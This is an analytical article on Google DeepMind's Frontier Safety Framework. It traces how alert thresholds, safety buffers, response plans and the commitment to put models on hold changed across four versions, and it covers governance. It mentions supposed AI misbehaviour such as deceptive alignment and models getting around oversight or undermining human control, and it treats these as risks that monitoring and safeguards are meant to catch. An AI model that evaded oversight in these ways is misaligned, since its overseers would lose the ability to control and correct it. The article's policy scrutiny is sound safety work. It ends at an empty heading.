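# Response plans and holds on development in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

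## What the framework is and what sets a response in motion

The Frontier Safety Framework is a public document in which Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, explains how it looks for dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models and what it does when it finds them. It covers severe harms, such as those from a model that gives real help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, or one that undermines human control. Google's other safety practices cover the rest. Rival developers Anthropic and OpenAI have similar documents, called the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework respectively. Google DeepMind was the third frontier company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk.

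Under a framework of this kind, a developer names in advance the capability at which a model would become dangerous without safeguards, tests often enough to see that point coming, and tries to have the safeguards ready in time. In version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company wrote that if the safeguards were not ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps. The current version has no such sentence. How much that change matters depends on the rest of the framework, starting with what triggers a response.

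The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) covers what the company calls frontier models. Its glossary describes these as highly general models whose agentic and reasoning abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". Because the comparison is with Google's own models, the term in practice means the top of the Gemini family. Successive versions count as one model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. An updated Gemini therefore does not automatically count as a new model, which affects when tests take place.

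Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework on its website. They differ in the risks they cover and in what prompts a test:

| Version | Date | Risk domains | When Google DeepMind tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning research and development (ML R&D) | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (an aim) |
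| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); cyber; ML R&D; deceptive alignment (exploratory) | "Regularly" |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; ML R&D; misalignment (exploratory) | For a new model's first release outside Google, then after a material gain in capability |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; ML R&D and misalignment, now a single domain | As in 3.0, with a further condition for repeat tests |

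### From a threat to an alert

The process starts with threat modelling. For a domain such as biology, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the minimal set of capabilities the model would need for each. That set is the critical capability level, or CCL.

Version 1.0 explains most plainly why Google DeepMind put a CCL at the point where a model can significantly enable a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. Non-experts do not know how to obtain or misuse many dangerous biological agents. A language model that supplied plausible attack strategies or detailed instructions would remove that obstacle.

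A CCL describes what a model can do without its safeguards. Google DeepMind may still judge a model that reaches a CCL fit for release if the safeguards keep the capability away from people who would misuse it. Reaching a CCL also doesn't prove that harm would follow. Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says that the company chose its levels conservatively and that their relation to real-world harm is unclear.

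Version 3.1 has these domains and levels:

- CBRN: the model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm "at severe scale".
- Cyber: the model gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to do the same.
- Harmful manipulation (exploratory): the model can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as a reasonable expectation.
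- ML R&D and misalignment: there are two CCLs. One is a substantial acceleration of AI progress through use of the model. The other is the ability to automate fully the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs), which are lower levels for significant but not severe harm. An April 2026 note on the page for *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, presents TCLs as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. There are two so far. One is a milder form of the CBRN level, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use relevant details of its deployment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the company's newest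 frontier model, follows this division, assessing TCLs for CBRN and loss of control but not for cyber or manipulation.

Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to any of these levels. These test for the specific abilities identified through threat modelling. A model may do worse on such a test by itself than it would inside a well-built product. The testers therefore try to add suitable scaffolding (software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks) and extra computing time, so that they can also learn something about the systems that others will build with the model.

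Each CCL has an alert threshold, a result that should flag that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of assessment. In version 1.0 this was a "pass" on a set of early warning evaluations. Version 2.0 introduced the term "alert threshold", and under version 3.1 the threshold may draw on expert assessments and other information as well as scores. The evaluations also measure how close a model is to a TCL, but only CCLs have alert thresholds and the response plans that follow an alert.

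The ML R&D acceleration CCL fits this scheme badly. Since version 3.0, its definition has been that a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development, resulting in substantially faster progress. The wording in version 2.0 was "can or has been used", with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Read literally, the newer wording describes something Google can confirm only once it has happened, so a warning has to come from signs of a trend. Google DeepMind allows itself to use information about its own research progress here, because it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than it does, whereas an attacker might well put more effort into drawing out a weapons capability than Google's testers do.

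### The safety buffer

Models improve between tests, and an alert is useless if it comes after a model has reached the CCL. When it announced the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". In version 1.0, the company aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Effective compute combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and raw computation into one figure, using scaling laws, which relate those inputs to performance. Google DeepMind roughly estimates that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

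Google DeepMind planned to make the buffer as wide as the interval between tests. It would design evaluations that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the Critical Capability Level (CCL).

Suppose that a line of models would reach the cyber CCL at 60 units of effective compute, though nobody knows this figure beforehand. If the evaluations work as intended, models pass them once they have at least a sixth of that compute, or 10 units. Google tests a model with 4 units, and it does not pass. The next test is due at 24 units, six times as much. This time the model passes, which triggers the alert, and Google draws up its response plan. Effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of 2.5 to reach the CCL.

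On these assumptions, an alert always comes before the CCL. A model that does not pass a test has fewer than 10 units of effective compute, so the next test, at six times as many, still comes before the CCL at 60. The amount of warning varies widely, though. If the tests had fallen at 9 and 54 units, the first might not have raised an alert, and the second would have raised one with only 11 percent more effective compute to go. The buffer was designed to guarantee an alert before the CCL, but the alert could still come too late to build the safeguards. The scheme also relied on the company's confidence that a model would be able to pass its tests a full interval before reaching the CCL, which an abrupt jump in ability could prove wrong.

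Later versions dropped the fixed intervals. In version 2.0, the company said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional gain. It also said it might test more often or move the alert threshold if the buffer became inadequate. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) tied assessment to the first external deployment of a new frontier model and, after that, to any version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

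Version 3.1 keeps those events but requires a fresh assessment of a later version of a model only if Google DeepMind also believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for regarding the model's risk as acceptable. To judge this, staff look at each version after a post-training run, using its size, provenance and scores on general benchmarks, and sometimes a light form of the early warning evaluations. Low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, can go ahead without a full assessment if the responsible internal body accepts the risk.

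The change makes some sense, because a test before release can still affect the release, and a calendar would force tests on models that had hardly changed. But outsiders could check the company's record against the old schedule. Under version 3.1, the buffer has to cover whatever gap falls between two assessments, and the text gives no figure for it. The glossary describes alert thresholds as set "marginally earlier" than CCLs, which is hard to reconcile with a wide buffer.

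### After the alert

Once a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the CCL and analyses the risk, consulting internal and outside experts as needed. It uses the results to shape the response plan. If the model is far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may include a new alert threshold. Otherwise, most plans consist mainly of mitigations, which the framework divides into two kinds.

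Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and use all of the model's capabilities. Version 3.1 extends this protection to tampering as well as theft. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each CCL on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The CCLs in the three misuse domains get "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 with additions against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The two ML R&D CCLs get levels 3 and 4. The company adds that the whole frontier AI field would have to adopt level 4.

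Deployment mitigations apply to the model in service. They include safety training, monitoring of inputs and outputs, action against abusive accounts, detection and patching of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training), and user identity checks. When the concern is the model's own behavior, they also include limits on what it can do and monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

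The last step is review, in which Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains with the mitigations in place and an internal governance function decides whether that risk is acceptable. If the model has reached a CCL, a safety case supports the assessment. Google DeepMind can reopen the assessment if incidents occur after release.

### Alerts, CCLs and findings of "cannot rule out"

When a model crosses an alert threshold, a CCL may not be far off at the current pace of progress. Google DeepMind must then examine the model more closely and make a plan, though the closer examination may show that the model is still far from the CCL.

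A model reaches a CCL when, without safeguards, it has the capabilities that the threat modelling identified as enough for severe harm. From then on, the company needs a safety case before a general release.

A developer cannot rule out a CCL when its tests no longer give good grounds for saying that the model lacks the capability but do not show that the model has it. The model may actually be below the level or above it. Version 3.1 has no separate rule for this situation. Its conditions for going ahead start from an assessment that either "indicates" that no level has been reached or indicates that one has. A cautious company would treat the model as if it had reached the CCL, but the text does not say so explicitly.

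In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". It named the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the stealth and situational awareness TCL. Saying that Google cannot rule out the model *approaching* these levels is weaker than saying it cannot rule out the model having reached them. The stealth level is harder to interpret because its definition also depends on what Google cannot rule out. A model is at that level when, without further safeguards, Google cannot exclude that the model would significantly undermine human control. thezvi called the way the report sets out its thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

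## What four versions say about putting a model on hold

Google DeepMind has published only two sentences about a hold, one in version 1.0 and one in version 2.0. Each appears in the passage on applying mitigations, just after the response plan. How far each sentence commits the company depends on what triggers the hold, how strong the verb is, what has to stop, what the company may do instead, and when the hold ends.

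To compare the versions, suppose that in March a Gemini model still in training crosses the alert threshold for the cyber CCL, but the security measures Google considers right for models at that level will not be ready until June.

### Version 1.0

Google DeepMind began by noting that "a model may reach evaluation thresholds before mitigations at appropriate levels are ready." In that case, it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise set of early warning evaluations. The stated aim was to ensure that models do not reach CCLs without appropriate security mitigations and that Google does not deploy models with CCLs without appropriate deployment mitigations.

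The trigger applies when a model has passed a test and a safeguard is late. Nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is first, so the model in the example sets it off in March. The phrase "appropriate levels" is the weak point. Version 1.0 had five levels of security and four of deployment mitigation, but Google DeepMind had not yet decided which levels each CCL required and listed this as future work. Staff would have had to decide how much security the cyber CCL needed before they could tell whether that security was late.

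"Would" is a little softer than "will", which Google DeepMind used in the same passage for drawing up a response plan, but "would" still describes what the company does if the condition arises. The "or" weakens the commitment more, because Google could implement additional protocols instead of putting the model on hold and still have done what it wrote.

A sensible reason for the second option is that an alert alone doesn't show how far the model still is from the CCL, while a finer test might. If that test showed the model was well short of the CCL, Google could keep training through April without much danger.

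Finer tests don't make a model harder to steal, though. If they show in May that the model is about to reach the CCL, and the security work is still a month from done, more testing no longer serves the aim. Google has to stop training or finish the security work early, because further training would take the model over the CCL. The aim is therefore firmer than the means. Google can choose between the means, but either one must keep the model below the CCL until the security is ready. On a strict reading, the aim could apply only to "additional protocols", the words it follows. That changes little, because the alternative to a hold would still have to meet the aim to be good enough.

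The words "deployment or development" leave open which of the two has to stop, but the aim also settles that. Missing security is a reason to stop development, while a lack of deployment safeguards is a reason to stop release.

However, version 1.0 does not specify when a hold ends, although the aim implies that a hold lasts until the mitigations are ready. It also does not specify what Google DeepMind would do if tests found that a model had already passed the CCL. The rule on release would still apply to such a model, but the security aim would already have failed.

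The sentence stood for less than nine months, until version 2.0 replaced the first framework on 4 February 2025. Google DeepMind had described the first framework as exploratory and as a pilot, and aimed to have it implemented by early 2025. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2.0, reported that the company had by then implemented the framework in its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0.

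### Version 2.0

Under version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), the response plan "may involve" a hold on release or on further development, which lasts until adequate mitigations "can be applied". This applies when a model crosses an alert threshold and staff then assess it as posing risks for which "readily available mitigations" may not be sufficient.

In version 2.0, the subject of the sentence changes from "we" to the response plan, and "would" becomes "may involve". The plan can therefore leave out a hold, and Google doesn't have to explain why. Version 1.0 at least limited Google to a hold or some other protocol that served the aim. Under version 2.0, Google could stop training the model in the example, carry on as before, or do something in between without contradicting the sentence.

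Version 2.0 also dropped the aim, and no new aim replaced the part about security. Google DeepMind instead recommended a security level for each CCL, which it described as the minimum that the frontier AI field should apply, and reserved the right to adjust the levels. Nothing in the document rules out a model reaching a CCL before that security is in place.

In version 2.0, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind turned its earlier aim of putting release on hold into a procedure, but did not keep the aim of putting development on hold. Under that version, a model that has reached a CCL becomes generally available "only after" a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. Version 1.0 had a comparable rule at just one of its four deployment levels, and Google DeepMind presented the options at those levels as illustrative.

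Version 2.0 improved on the first in some respects. It has an end condition, and the condition is about safeguards, so a hold would not run out on a fixed date or because a competitor had released something. ("Can be applied" is looser than "have been applied", however. Read literally, a hold could end once the safeguards were available.)

The new trigger also covers cases that the old one could miss. If the security work in the example finished on time in February, but testers found in March that a capable attacker could still get to the weights, the condition in version 1.0 would arguably not be met, because the mitigations at the planned level would be ready. Version 2.0 instead considers whether the available mitigations are good enough for the risk, and doubt is enough to meet its condition, which covers mitigations that "may not be sufficient". However, it adds a judgment between the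 alert and the hold, so late safeguards don't trigger a hold if staff assess the risk as low.

In version 1.0, more precise evaluations were a possible substitute for a hold when safeguards were missing. Version 2.0 instead lists additional capability assessments as a response to a model that is still "quite distant from a CCL". This is a better use of extra testing, because a model far from the danger level mostly needs monitoring.

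### Versions 3.0 and 3.1

Google DeepMind removed the hold sentence in version 3.0, on 22 September 2025. It kept the description of what happens at an alert threshold almost word for word, and it kept the sentence about models that are still quite distant from a CCL. In version 2.0, that sentence had opened with "Conversely" to mark the contrast with a hold, so the company removed that word too. Of the two example responses, one heavy and one light, only the light one remained.

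Version 3.1 did not restore the sentence. The light response became an update to the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind added a glossary in which response plans serve "to prepare for future models reaching a CCL". That purpose concerns future models, whereas a hold would stop the model that set off the alert. Neither document contains the words "on hold", "pause" or "halt".

The closest thing to a hold is a general statement about release. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind said it believed its process allowed it to "reliably prevent models posing unacceptable levels of risk from being deployed". In version 3.1, it repeated the statement without "reliably".

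Under the current text, Google assesses in March how close the example model is to the cyber CCL and draws up a plan. If the model reaches the CCL in May, Google cannot release it externally until the governance function accepts the remaining risk. Training may continue if Google judges the security adequate under the risk acceptance criteria introduced in version 3.0, but the text does not commit Google to stopping if it judges the security inadequate.

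| Part of the hold sentence | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model passes early warning evaluations before mitigations at appropriate levels are ready | A model crosses an alert threshold, and staff judge that readily available mitigations may not be enough for its risks | No hold sentence |
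| Verb | "would put on hold" | "may involve putting … on hold" | None |
| What stops | Further deployment or development | Deployment or further development | None |
| Alternatives | Additional protocols, such as more precise evaluations | Unlimited, since the plan need not include a hold | None |
| End condition | Not stated, though the aim implies one | Until adequate mitigations can be applied | None |
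| Stated aim | No CCL without appropriate security, and no deployment at a CCL without appropriate safeguards | None | None |

### Whether Google DeepMind announced or explained the changes

Google DeepMind did neither, in its announcements or in the framework itself. The February 2025 post lists three key updates: recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for deployment mitigations, and an approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google DeepMind described the new deployment procedure as more rigorous and justified it by saying that all critical capabilities warrant such a thorough process. The post does not mention the move from "would" to "may".

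The September 2025 post doesn't mention the deletion either. Flynn and colleagues presented the new manipulation CCL, the extended treatment of misalignment, and a sharper risk assessment process with "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". They wrote that the update drew on lessons from implementing earlier versions and on evolving best practice, an explanation broad enough to cover almost any edit.

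The framework's record of changes doesn't show that Google DeepMind once wrote about holds, so a reader has to open the old documents and compare them to find out. In version 3.0, the record gives only the dates of the two earlier versions. In version 3.1, it lists six changes, all made in that version, and the entry for version 3.0 is again only a date.

The evidence suggests that no later version has restored the sentence. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* has version 3.1 at the top of its list. Rijo (2026), in the trade press article *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, confirmed that this was still the newest version on 23 September 2026. The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is consistent with this, because it uses TCLs, which only version 3.1 has.

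### METR's classification

The best-known comparison of frontier AI safety policies is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind thanked METR for its advice on version 1.0 of the framework. The paper covers twelve developers and lists Google DeepMind among nine with conditions for halting deployment. It also lists Google DeepMind among eight with conditions for halting development, which METR defines as commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before adequate mitigations can be put in place.

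That classification looks odd for a framework with no sentence about a hold. METR's survey first appeared in August 2024, when version 1.0 was current, but in the December 2025 edition METR names version 3.0 and quotes pages 6 and 7, which contain the risk acceptance criteria. The classification is therefore not left over from the first edition. The same excerpt appears under both headings.

According to the quoted passage, Google DeepMind will deem a model that has reached a CCL to pose an acceptable level of risk "for further development or deployment, if, for example", deployment mitigations have brought the risk down to an appropriate level and the security of the weights is adequate. METR presumably counted the passage because it includes the words "further development".

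METR's excerpt omits the sentences in which Google DeepMind limits the condition on deployment mitigations. For the misuse domains, the condition is "required only for external deployment, not further development". For ML R&D, it also covers large-scale internal deployment, but not further development. So only the condition on security affects whether training may continue.

Even the security condition falls short of a commitment to halt development. It would amount to one only under two assumptions. The first is that a model which fails the listed conditions poses an unacceptable risk, but the words "for example" leave room for Google to accept the model on other grounds. The second is that Google stops developing any model whose risk it cannot accept. The framework has such a rule for external release, which happens only after the governance function approves the safety case, but it has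 no equivalent for development.

METR's reading still has some support. METR wants a halt in development mainly because someone might steal a dangerous model whose weights the developer had not secured, and security is the one condition that Google DeepMind applies to further development. It would be strange to publish that condition and then ignore a failure to meet it. METR also points to risks such as deceptive alignment, which it thinks a developer may be able to catch only during training. Version 3.0 does not support METR's reading for these risks, because Google DeepMind called its misalignment CCLs illustrative and attached no explicit acceptance criteria to them.

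Readers have to infer a halt from Google DeepMind's excerpt on halting development in METR's list, whereas the excerpts from the other seven developers all use a word for stopping. Microsoft "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Meta "will stop development" at its critical threshold if mitigation fails, and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, writes that development "must be paused" if it cannot reach the necessary security level. NVIDIA's language is the loosest of the group, but it still refers to mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". METR did not put Amazon in the group for development, although Amazon writes plainly that it will not deploy a model until it has added appropriate safeguards.

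So METR's case is well supported on deployment but weakly supported on development. Version 3.1 strengthens it a little, because Google DeepMind now deems a model acceptable "if" it meets the conditions, without "for example", which makes the list look complete. The change log's only entry for that edit is a general one about more detail on risk management, which Rijo counts as editorial. frontierrisk, which viewed the update favourably overall, describes that part as a restructuring. But even a complete list of conditions for accepting a risk does not commit Google to stop training when a model fails them.

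### Weakening or replacement

One possible explanation is that Google DeepMind backed away from the idea of stopping development. The changes in wording fit this explanation, since "would" became "may" and the statement was then removed, with no public notice of either change. The editing of version 3.0 also fits, because it kept the sentence about light responses and removed the one next to it about heavy responses.

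The other explanation is that the company replaced the hold with something more systematic. The version that dropped the hold sentence also introduced the risk acceptance criteria, and Flynn and colleagues presented explicit decisions on acceptable risk as an improvement. If a model needs approval before release, it is already on hold until it gets that approval, and a separate sentence saying so is redundant. Version 3.0 also extended the approval rule from general availability to external deployments and, for the ML R&D levels, large-scale internal ones.

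The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes beside the developers' policies, gives some circumstantial support for replacement. Under the code, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, marketing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must first take measures to make the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 is also organised around acceptable risk, and its section on updates used the code's term "systemic risk", which Google DeepMind changed to "significant and severe risk" in version 3.1. The drafters may well have had the code in mind. If so, they left out its most restrictive word, "only", which makes acceptable risk a condition of proceeding. The framework's phrase "will be deemed acceptable if, for example" introduces some ways for risk to count as acceptable, but the framework never makes acceptable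 risk a condition of continuing development.

"Replacement" describes the change for release well, because a rule that release waits for approval is stronger than a remark that a plan may include a wait, however much judgment goes into the approval. It is a poor description of the change for development. Version 1.0 aimed to keep models from reaching a CCL without appropriate security. The later criteria deal with security once a model has reached a CCL, and they allow Google to accept a lower level than it recommends if it considers that level adequate.

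The dates also matter to the charge of weakening. Google DeepMind removed the commitment in February 2025, when it changed "would" to "may" and dropped the aim. The sentence it deleted seven months later, in September, was not binding, because a plan that "may involve" a hold can always do without one. But that sentence had openly acknowledged that stopping was among the company's options, and it contained the only end condition the company had ever published for a hold. The published texts don't show why the company made either change.

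## What a response plan contains and who approves it

Without the hold sentence, Google DeepMind's main commitment after an alert is to draw up a response plan. None of the four versions of the framework sets a format, a deadline or a responsible author for the plan. The framework defines the plan only in a few sentences about its contents.

A response plan is a set of actions, usually built around mitigations. In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind based the plan on its analysis of the CCL and the evaluation results, and also considered the model's deployment context and any other risks the review had flagged. Since version 2.0, it has based the plan on the closer assessment that follows an alert.

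For the Gemini model in the earlier example, which crosses the cyber alert threshold in March, the security part of the plan would aim for Security Level 2+. According to version 3.1, this level may add measures such as background checks on staff with sensitive access, reviews of training data for signs of tampering, and round-the-clock incident response. For deployment, staff would build safeguards against misuse, try to break them with automated tests and red teams (people who play the attacker), estimate the remaining risk, and improve the safeguards where they fall short.

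However, Google DeepMind may wait until after the alert to choose these measures. Under version 3.1, the specific mitigations "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached", meaning a TCL or a CCL, in light of the threats at that time. Choosing later makes sense because attacks and defences change, and a safeguard chosen too early may be the wrong one. But waiting uses up the warning time that the alert was meant to provide. In the example, the security work takes from March to June. If staff wait until the model reaches the CCL in May to decide what to build, the same three months of work end in August, and until then the model's weights have less protection than Google wanted.

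### Responses short of a hold

Before version 3.1, the only responses short of a hold that Google described were mitigations and extra testing. Extra testing gives Google more information but does not change the original alarm.

Version 3.1 instead gives the example that the plan "may include updating the alert threshold" if Google judges that the model's risks remain acceptable and that its capabilities remain distant from the CCL. The condition about risk is new and makes the option harder to use. Version 3.1 no longer mentions extra testing at this point, but does not rule it out.

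An alert threshold is worth moving once a model has crossed it, because more capable successors will normally cross it too, and the threshold cannot distinguish a model just over it from one about to reach the CCL. The glossary of version 3.1 provides another reason, since it ties response plans to a "new alert threshold". Read literally, this means that a successor crossing the old threshold would not require a new plan, but one crossing a second threshold closer to the CCL would.

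Whether an update is sound depends on how far below the CCL it sets the alert threshold. Suppose a model reaches the cyber CCL when it scores 100 on a test, and models gain at most 15 points between assessments. An alert threshold of 80 works because a model that scores 79 can score at most 94 at the next assessment, so the alert comes before the model reaches the CCL.

Now a model scores 82. Staff study the model and find that the test overstates its abilities, because models with high scores still fail at steps a real attack would require. They conclude that the CCL corresponds to a score of about 120. Raising the threshold to 100 is sound recalibration, since a model at 99 could reach only 114 by the next assessment.

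Suppose instead that the study finds nothing wrong with the test, but staff raise the threshold to 90 because 82 still seems well short of 100. If the next model scores 89, there is no alert. If the one after that scores 104, the alert comes only after the model has passed the CCL. To guarantee a warning before a model reaches the CCL, the gap between the threshold and the CCL must be at least as large as the biggest gain a model could make between assessments. Several small increases in the threshold could make the gap too small, even if each one looked harmless.

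Google DeepMind says updates are meant to keep the safety buffer "appropriate", which rules out the second kind of change if staff take that purpose seriously. But version 3.1 sets no minimum buffer and does not require new evidence about the test. If a threshold really is only "marginally earlier" than its CCL, a model that crosses it can be far from the CCL only if the test gave a false alarm or Google DeepMind had set the threshold too low. So staff who use this option should be able to explain what was wrong with the old threshold.

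### The flagged model and its successors

In versions 1.0 to 3.0, the plan is about the model that set off the alert. Under version 1.0, staff consider that model's deployment context. The hold in version 2.0 would have applied to that model, and the lighter response in version 3.0 depends on how far the model is from the CCL. Under section 1.3.3 of version 3.1, on risk mitigation, staff likewise assess the flagged model, and the option of a new threshold depends on that model's risks and capabilities.

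The phrase "future models" in the glossary's definition of response plans is some evidence for the opposite reading, since Google DeepMind refers readers to the glossary for its definitions.

Reading "models" broadly would reconcile the two passages. According to the glossary, the word may refer to a checkpoint (a saved state of a model) or to a later version. "Future models" could then include the same Gemini after another month of training. But Google counts versions from the same foundational training run as one model. Under that rule, a future model would be one from a new training run, and the plan would not cover the flagged Gemini that had triggered it.

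The narrower reading has some logic to it, since Version 3.1 deems a model that has reached no TCL or CCL an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. A model that has crossed only an alert threshold may therefore need no special permission, and the preparation may be for what happens later. If the flagged model turns out to have reached the CCL, the usual review before release still applies.

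Under version 2.0, staff could decide that the available safeguards might not be enough for a model just short of a CCL, and plan a response for that model. On the narrower reading of version 3.1, Google could release the model with its ordinary safeguards and plan a response only for its successor. A small error in measuring the distance to the CCL could then be serious, because the released model might already have reached it.

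Section 1.3.3 is probably the better guide to what Google does, because it describes the steps staff take, while the glossary only summarises their purpose. Under that section, staff still analyse the flagged model's risk, and mitigations remain central to most plans. But version 3.1 does not state that Google must finish the plan before releasing the model that triggered it.

### Who has to approve what

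Only version 2.0 provides for anyone to approve the response plan itself:

| Version | What needs internal approval | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Not stated | No body named |
| 2.0 | The response plan; the safety case before general availability | For the plan, "corporate governance bodies such as" three named councils; for the safety case, an unnamed body |
| 3.0 | The safety case before external deployment and, for ML R&D, large-scale internal deployment | "The appropriate governance function" |
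| 3.1 | The remaining risk before external deployment and, for ML R&D and misalignment, high-risk internal deployment | "The appropriate governance function" |

Google DeepMind wrote that appropriate bodies "will" review and approve the plan, and named three councils as examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities), the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The plan needed approval, but the wording "such as" and "and/or" meant that just one of these councils, or another appropriate body, could give it. The AGI Safety Council was also responsible for periodically reviewing how the company carried out the framework.

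Version 3.0 removed the councils' names and the provision for approving response plans. The "governance function" that replaced the councils rules on models that have reached a CCL or, under version 3.1, a TCL. A model that has crossed only an alert threshold has a response plan, but neither version requires a senior body to approve that plan. Staff could therefore move an alert threshold under version 3.1 without going to the governance function. Google's governance bodies review an assessment of how well the company has followed the framework at least once a year, but the text does not show whether they look at individual plans.

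Version 3.1 added a governance section of one short paragraph. In it, Google DeepMind describes its internal structure as well established and comprehensive, with clearly allocated responsibilities, procedures for escalating problems, and legal, compliance and safety reviews. frontierrisk called the section "thin" because it does not explain who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

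Google may have removed the names so that it would not have to revise a public document each time it renamed or merged a committee. That does not explain why it also dropped the approval of plans.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more specific about who decides. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Leadership can overrule the advisers, but outsiders at least know who is responsible if that happens.

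### What is known about the councils

According to Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety*, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council. The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advises and works with research and product teams. Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future powerful systems. The page does not list the councils' other members or explicitly give either council the power to stop a release. Version 2.0 of the framework names the Trust & Compliance Council but does not describe it.

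According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews model launches and "approves model releases". This forum may be the framework's "governance function", or part of it, but Google does not connect the two. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. Its members are the most senior of any body Google describes, but it only advises the board and management.

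The reviewers do not seem very independent. Ibrahim, King and Legg do not have product titles, but they are executives of the company whose models they review. Version 1.0 also lists King and Legg among the leaders of the work on the framework. This should help them understand its rules, but it makes them less impartial when they have to judge from a plan whether those rules are adequate. The membership of the Launch Review forum matters more, because a forum dominated by people responsible for shipping Gemini would be a weaker check than one led by safety staff. Google's description of the forum does not include its membership.

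Google reorganised its AI division in 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, already DeepMind's chief technology officer and chief AI architect, was to become its senior vice-president, according to an August AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). The change gave a leader from the development side a more senior position, but it does not show whether he has any say in safety reviews.

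Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which is closer to the company's lobbying and policy work. Some people inside the company worried that the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks in new models. The move could instead free the team from pressure by the managers who build and launch those models. But the team would then be part of a department that defends the company to governments, which has its own reasons to prefer reassuring findings. It is unclear whether the move affects the Responsibility and Safety Council.

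### When Google would tell a government

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind was only "exploring" policies for alerting outside bodies. It might have alerted them when a model met an evaluation threshold, which comes before the Critical Capability Level. In some cases, it might also have told them about its mitigation plans and how well the mitigations had worked.

Since version 2.0, the framework has had a disclosure clause with a later trigger. If Google assesses that a model has reached a CCL and that this poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it "aims" to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities where this would help make frontier AI safer. The information may include details of the model, evaluation results and mitigation plans, subject to confidentiality. The clause does not name an authority or set a deadline.

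In the cyber example, the March alert would not trigger the clause, because the model had not reached the CCL. The clause also would not apply if the model reached the CCL in May and Google judged its safeguards adequate, because the clause covers only unmitigated risk. It would apply if the model reached the CCL while its security was inadequate and Google judged that the danger to the public was material. Sharing information could be useful then, because the model might still be unreleased and outsiders might not know that it existed. But Google makes each of these judgments itself, and because it only "aims" to share the information, it could choose not to.

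The framework does not require Google to publish a response plan, so the company can keep the plan private, including any decision to move an alert threshold. Google does publish a lot about the models it releases, including a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon that is 217 pages long by thezvi's count.

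## Holding back release compared with holding back development

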